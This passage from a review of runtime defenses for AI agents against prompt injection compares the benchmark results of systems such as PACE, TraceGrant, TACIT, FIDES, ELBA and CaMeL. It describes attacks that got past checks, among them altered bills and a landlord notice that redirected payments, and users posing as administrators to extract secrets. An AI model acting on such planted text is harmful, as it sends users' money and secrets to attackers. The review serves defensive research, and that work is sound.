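3. A model proposes a *lease*, a short-lived permission for one operation with particular arguments. The lease must point to the part of the user's request that contains `org/proj`.
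4. A deterministic checker verifies that each field comes from the right source and that the lease stays within the user's authority.
5. The runtime performs the call, and the lease expires after one issue.

A lease for `attacker/repo` fails at the fourth step because the user's request doesn't contain that name. The PDF's text can still influence the issue's body.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. When they removed the division between sources by treating all four as one trusted source, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have rejected, or 94 percent. But a replay tests only how the checker handles a given request, and the researchers haven't yet tested attackers who adapt to the labeling or to the model that writes leases.

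For the invoice step, IntentCap could fix the supplier and the ledger account from the user's request. The total is an observed value, so the environment may supply it. A lease with a total of 18,400 would presumably pass.

### Comparing effects with the request

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, argue that reviewing a tool before installing it often can't establish whether it is safe. Their example is a skill (a package of code and written instructions for the model) that sends mail. The code sends whatever the model writes. One version of the instructions tells the model to use a fixed template, and another tells it to copy in a password. A reviewer who examines only the code can't tell the two versions apart, so the runtime still has to check each message.

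PACE makes two checks just before a tool runs. The effect check uses the tool's schema to work out what the call would do, to which resource, and whether the change would last. It then compares these effects with permissions that ordinary code has derived from the user's authenticated request. Text from a model can't add to these permissions. The effect check has nine parts, including the budget, data confidentiality and whether the permission is still current. The influence check looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect.

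In the strict design, a call must pass both the influence check and the effect check. Li and colleagues tested a looser version, which can restore a call that the influence check blocked if the effect check accepts it. It may also allow a reversible call with no lasting effect even if the call exceeds the user's authority or the budget. Their proofs therefore don't cover everything the tested version did.

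PACE was tested on eight benchmarks with three models and compared with other defenses. Each of the 79 comparisons covered one type of attack and one model. PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of them and tied for lowest in 14. In the other three, another defense stopped more attacks but left the agent much less useful. Compared with an undefended agent, PACE lowered task performance by at most 2.9 percentage points on any full benchmark.

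Attacks can still succeed often against a defense that outperforms others. On a strengthened version of InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, 30.8 percent of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded despite PACE, compared with 50.5 percent without any defense.

Li and colleagues also tested the checks separately with the model Qwen-3.8-27B on a subset of the cases. AgentDyn, in the table below, is a benchmark of changing environments.

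| Defense | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Influence check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The influence check stopped the attacks mostly by blocking the agent's useful calls too, because almost every useful call depends on something the agent has read. The effect check was nearly as secure and let the agent do far more of its work. On AgentDyn, though, even the full system halved the number of completed tasks, a much larger loss than on the full benchmark.

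A further test used an automated search to find attacks that would get past PACE. The search succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE, although with so few cases the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11 percent. Every attack aimed at something outside the user's authority, so the test did not cover attacks within it, such as putting a false total in a permitted ledger entry.

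### When a model writes the grant

Writing grants by hand takes time. Two of AgentBound's designers spent eight hours each writing manifests for 48 servers, about 20 minutes per server, and those manifests contained only general permissions. A model can write manifests faster, but its mistakes become part of the security policy.

Testing an agent on ordinary work is much more likely to reveal a grant that is too narrow than one that is too wide. Somebody notices when a task fails for lack of permission, but an extra permission doesn't stop the task from succeeding, so it goes unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

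Bühler and colleagues compared their handwritten manifests with ones a model generated. The two agreed on 787 of 816 decisions, or 96 percent, where each decision was whether to grant one permission to one server. This percentage overstates how well the model did, because it includes obvious omissions, such as the microphone on servers that clearly don't need one. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Across the 29 differences, the model left out 23 permissions and added 6.

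Permissions for a single task can also be too narrow. In Progent, another defense for agents, a model writes the policy during the run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without attacks, the agent completed 68 percent of tasks, compared with 78 percent with AgentCap's handwritten policies. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

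In *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a contract from the user's request and the tool schemas before the agent reads any outside content, much as CaMeL fixes its plan first. The contract lists the permitted operations, the steps the task requires, the permitted sources for each important argument, and the evidence that would show the task is complete.

Ordinary code then checks the contract's form and consistency. It rejects a contract that refers to a nonexistent tool, contains steps that depend on each other in a circle, or gives no source for a payment's recipient. These checks can't determine whether the user wanted a payment.

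Liao and colleagues compared contracts for AgentDojo's 97 tasks with references written by human annotators. Five contracts were too narrow and none was too wide, though with only 97 cases, the true rate of overly wide contracts could still be about 3 percent. All 97 had passed the automatic check, so this comparison doesn't show that the check would catch a bad contract.

They also designed 100 attacks with full knowledge of TraceGrant, and two succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had changed the account number and amount in the bill. The contract allowed both values to come from the bill, so every check passed.

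In the second case, the user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a notice from the landlord, and the attacker added a new account number to the notice. The contract restricted which payment the agent could change and where the amount could come from, but it left out the recipient because that field was optional. The agent changed the recipient to the attacker's account. The comparison of contracts had covered every AgentDojo task and found no contract that was too wide, which suggests that the human references also left out the recipient.

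A checker could prevent the second attack by requiring a permitted source for every argument that affects where money goes, including optional ones. To prevent the first, it would need another record of the correct account.

The damage a model's mistake can do depends on whether the checker has a separate limit to compare the model's output with. In IntentCap, a lease can't go beyond the files and destinations in the user's request, even if an attacker fully controls the model that writes the lease. TraceGrant's checker has no independent limit, so a model's misreading of the request can become a valid contract even without an attacker. IntentCap requires users to select files and name destinations explicitly, which is more work than typing "deal with this month's invoices".

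### When people have to decide

The remaining option is to ask the user, but people who see constant prompts stop reading them, which Adam and colleagues call alert fatigue.

Suppose the company records 200 invoices a day and a clerk has to approve the fetch, the completion and the ledger entry for each. That is 600 requests a day, or 100 minutes of work at ten seconds each. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the clerk will see one about every 17 working days, after correctly approving thousands of harmless requests in a row.

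AgentBound reduces the number of prompts by asking when a server starts instead of at every call, although it asks again on each run if the directories change. Its security tests don't show whether this is enough, because one tester gave the approvals and knew what the servers should be allowed to do. Bühler and colleagues also sought expert review by sending generated manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers, but 71 never answered. Of the other 25, 17 approved the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9 percent corresponds to 17 approvals out of 21 decisions.

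Granting an agent too little access can leave users less protected than granting somewhat more, since they may turn the limits off. Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly turn off a sandbox that blocks all network access, because it prevents them from working.

It would be better for the clerk to approve a pattern once, before the agent reads anything from the supplier. The pattern could allow one fetch from the supplier's host, one completion without tools, and one entry in that supplier's account for each open invoice. The runtime would then prompt the clerk only for requests that don't fit, such as one with a new account number. If the prompt offers to remember the answer, and doing so allows every future write to the ledger, one hurried click recreates the session-wide grant.

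## What experiments have measured

Experiments on these systems measure both how many attacks fail and how many tasks the agent still completes, because a runtime that refused every request would stop every attack but the agent would get nothing done.

### How AgentDojo keeps score

Most of the experiments use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) or borrow its attacks. *AgentDojo* simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. A test case pairs one user task with one injection task and places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as on a web page or in the body of an email.

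AgentDojo's Slack setting has 21 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, which makes 105 pairs. The first version of the benchmark had 629 pairs across its four settings. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts, calendars and messages to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

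One of the tested defenses resembles a grant for a single task. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools that the task needs, and the agent runs with only those. This lowered the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5 percent. But in 17 percent of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack, so restricting the tools could not prevent it. A narrower grant that also fixed the tools' arguments might stop some of these attacks.

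### Keeping secrets out of the output

TACIT is designed to keep secret data away from the model that writes the agent's code. To test this, Odersky and colleagues built their own benchmark around a software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with 10 injections, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets, either openly or by posing as someone with authority, such as a system administrator in an emergency.

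Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in TACIT's `Classified` wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text. The last column covers only the 120 trials with a legitimate task.

| Model | Secrets | Trials without a leak | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain text | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 100% | 90.0% |
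| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain text | 91.6% | 88.3% |

With plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injection but gave secrets to two users who posed as someone else. MiniMax M2.5 gave away the secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them. It still scored 91.6 percent because most of the trials were injections, and only three of those succeeded.

The wrapper doesn't seem to have made the agents less useful. Sonnet even completed more tasks with it, though Odersky and colleagues suspect this is an artifact of their setup. Sonnet often ran out of turns or time, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

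The perfect security score follows almost directly from the design. A wrapped secret prints as asterisks, so it could reach the agent's output only if the compiler or the library had a flaw. The trials still check for such flaws, and they show that an agent can do real work on data it can't read, such as summarizing a confidential incident report. They don't test whether hostile text can corrupt a value, which is the problem with the invoice.

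### The cost in completed tasks

Agents complete about as many tasks when they write typed programs as when they make ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues compared the two on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Three models had completion rates 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed programs. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub, MiniMax M2.5 solved 125 with typed programs and 130 with ordinary tools, a difference that could easily be chance. When a program failed to compile, the model usually needed one or two more attempts.

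In the customer service tests, the typed functions matched the ordinary tools one for one. The results therefore measure only the overhead of the notation and exclude the much higher overhead of refusing calls.

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and measured how much refusals reduced task completion. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

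| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding label checks to the ordinary agent cut its average task completion rate from 84 to 42 percent, because its whole context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads an untrusted message. FIDES, which hides such messages in variables, completed 50 percent of tasks. It did worse than the ordinary agent with checks only on travel tasks, where the policies allow many tools to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

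Even a better model can't complete every task under these policies, because some banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues found that in about 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on data the agent reads, compared with 5 percent of the workspace tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks.

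With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without them.

These counts exclude some cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues judged harmless after reading them. They included attacks that changed a piece of text without changing the agent's actions or revealing a secret. An attack that only replaced 1,840 with 18,400 would be of this kind, so the count of zero doesn't mean that FIDES would have protected the ledger.

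Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company wouldn't have this advantage because it doesn't know in advance where an attacker will put hostile text.

CaMeL's own figures also date from 2025. Odersky and colleagues reproduce them next to results for TACIT, which they tested on the same two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. Both sets of figures are percentages of tasks completed.

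| System and model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 1.4 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.5 | 64.3 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| CaMeL, o4-mini | 81.4 | 74.3 | 62.5 | 68.6 |
| TACIT, o4-mini | 52.9 | 68.6 | 59.0 | 47.6 |

AgentDojo recorded one successful attack against each system with o4-mini and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of more than 900 trials per model. TACIT's one failure was a scoring error. A user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo scored the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack.

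Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion as comparable to CaMeL's, which is fair for most of the table. With o4-mini, however, TACIT was 29 points behind on workspace tasks and 21 behind on Slack tasks. CaMeL completed almost no travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro but three quarters of them with o4-mini, so a design's result with one model may be a poor predictor of its result with another.

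### When models resist without help

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks using four newer models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Every model resisted all 105 injections under each of three standard attack wordings, in both systems, even with the policies turned off. In 2024, 92 percent of the attacks on GPT-4o in the Slack setting succeeded.

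Researchers can no longer use the standard attacks to tell a good defense from no defense on these models. But the models may still be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues point out that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for finding attacks, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defenses.

The Slack tasks are still useful for measuring how much the policies reduce task completion. Across the four models, each system attempted 84 tasks without any attack. With policies off, ELBA completed 64 and CaMeL 61. With policies on, ELBA completed 37, a drop of 42 percent, and CaMeL completed 20, a drop of 67 percent.

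Zhou and colleagues attribute CaMeL's lower score to its fixed plans. But CaMeL also fixes its plan when its policies are off, and it then came within three tasks of ELBA. Under attack, ELBA's lead without policies was somewhat larger, at about 15 percent more tasks. Most of the gap appears only when policies are on, and each system enforced its own policies, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain if both enforced the same ones.

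With 21 tasks per model, chance can also affect the results. For one model, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 7-point lead for CaMeL to a 34-point lead for ELBA, in percentage points. The runs under attack provide more data, and with policies on and the most direct wording of the attack, every model's interval had ELBA ahead, by between 8 and 35 points. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it queries the model again after reading data.

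### Making the model obey the attacker

The models ignored the standard attacks, so Zhou and colleagues changed ELBA so that the models couldn't ignore them. An ELBA agent reads outside data by passing it to a sub-agent, whose prompt contains a task followed by the data. If the data contained `TODO:`, the marker that the direct attacks use, the modified version removed the task and sent only the data, so the attacker's text became the sub-agent's whole prompt.

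They ran the 105 pairs seven times with each model, for a total of 735 trials with policies and 735 without.

| Model | Injections resisted, policies on | Injections resisted, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT-5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
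| Claude Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The perfect scores include a correction. AgentDojo counted 29 of the 2,940 trials with policies as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address, which ELBA's policies normally allow. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found no violation.

This is the best evidence so far that runtime checks can protect an agent whose model no longer resists injections. Without policies, between 16 and 42 percent of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed, from between 67 and 76 percent to between 40 and 48 percent.

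An attacker could do worse than in this test, which Zhou and colleagues call a worst case. The models could still refuse the attacker's text or fail to carry it out, as happened in most trials without policies. The text was the same standard text as before and hadn't been rewritten to exploit something the policies permit. The benchmark's five attacker goals for Slack also don't include every harm that a permitted message could do. Zhou and colleagues didn't run this test on CaMeL, so it doesn't show which system is more secure, though they expect CaMeL would also block these attacks.

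A smaller ELBA experiment is closer to the invoice problem because it measured whether the values an agent writes are correct. In each of 100 tasks, an agent compiled a bibliography on a computer science topic. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) wrong in 19 of 1,002 entries. ELBA, which accepts only entries fetched from DBLP, made no such errors in 925 entries. The ordinary agent also used about 65 times as many input tokens. ELBA's restriction works because the developer is willing to trust DBLP. A mistake in DBLP would still pass, as would a false total on a supplier's page if the company trusted the supplier.

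### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a weak defense look strong, because the defense may recognize only the wordings in the set. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. They used automated methods that try an attack, measure how well it works and revise it, and they held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

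One of the 12 was Spotlighting, which relies on marks inside the prompt. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against it in as few as 1 percent of attempts, but attacks that Nasr and colleagues tuned against it succeeded in more than 95 percent. Debenedetti and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2024, when they warned that AgentDojo should not become a test with fixed attacks.

Such a search is less effective when the runtime makes the decision, because rewording a page changes neither its label nor the grant. An attacker who knows the policy would instead look for something harmful that the policy allows, like the altered bill that passed all of TraceGrant's checks. A good adaptive test of these systems would therefore vary the attacker's goal as well as the wording.

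The experiments on TACIT, FIDES and ELBA did little of this. TACIT's benchmark came closest, since some of its injections contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files, but the goal was always to get a secret into the agent's output.

Repeating a fixed attack also provides less evidence about a deterministic check than about a model. If ELBA's policy forbids an action and the code that enforces it is correct, the attack fails every time. But repeating the attacks, even for 735 trials, won't reveal a flaw in the code that none of them reach.

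### Who ran the tests

The teams that built TACIT, FIDES and ELBA also tested them, and like AgentCap's designers, they chose the policies or labels for tasks they could read beforehand. The comparison of ELBA with CaMeL is a partial exception because Zhou and colleagues hadn't built CaMeL, but they were comparing it with their own system. They have published their code, policies and raw data, so others can repeat the work. A conference of the Association for Computing Machinery accepted the TACIT paper, *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), after peer review, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments.

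*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo settings to see whether conclusions about security hold when conditions change. A similar test of runtimes would compare the results of policies that different teams wrote for the same tasks.

AgentDojo is also easier than much real work. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDyn, one of the benchmarks used to test PACE, has longer tasks, plans that must change along the way, and outside instructions that the agent should follow. A runtime can't do well on AgentDyn by ignoring all outside instructions, which may be why PACE completed so many fewer tasks on part of it. Because AgentDojo simulates its tools, no test on it could have revealed the flaw in Claude Cowork, where a real, permitted server accepted the attacker's key.

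The proof for ELBA applies to any program a model might write, while experiments can test only a limited set of attacks. However, the proof relies on the developer's types, labels and trusted libraries without verifying them.

There are few published figures from ordinary use on how often a runtime refuses legitimate requests, how many approvals a clerk has to give in a day, and how many of those approvals are mistakes. Proofs and benchmarks cannot provide these figures. Until more are published, a company could estimate how much label checks would disrupt its own agents' work by running the checks for a few weeks in a mode that records each refusal without enforcing it.
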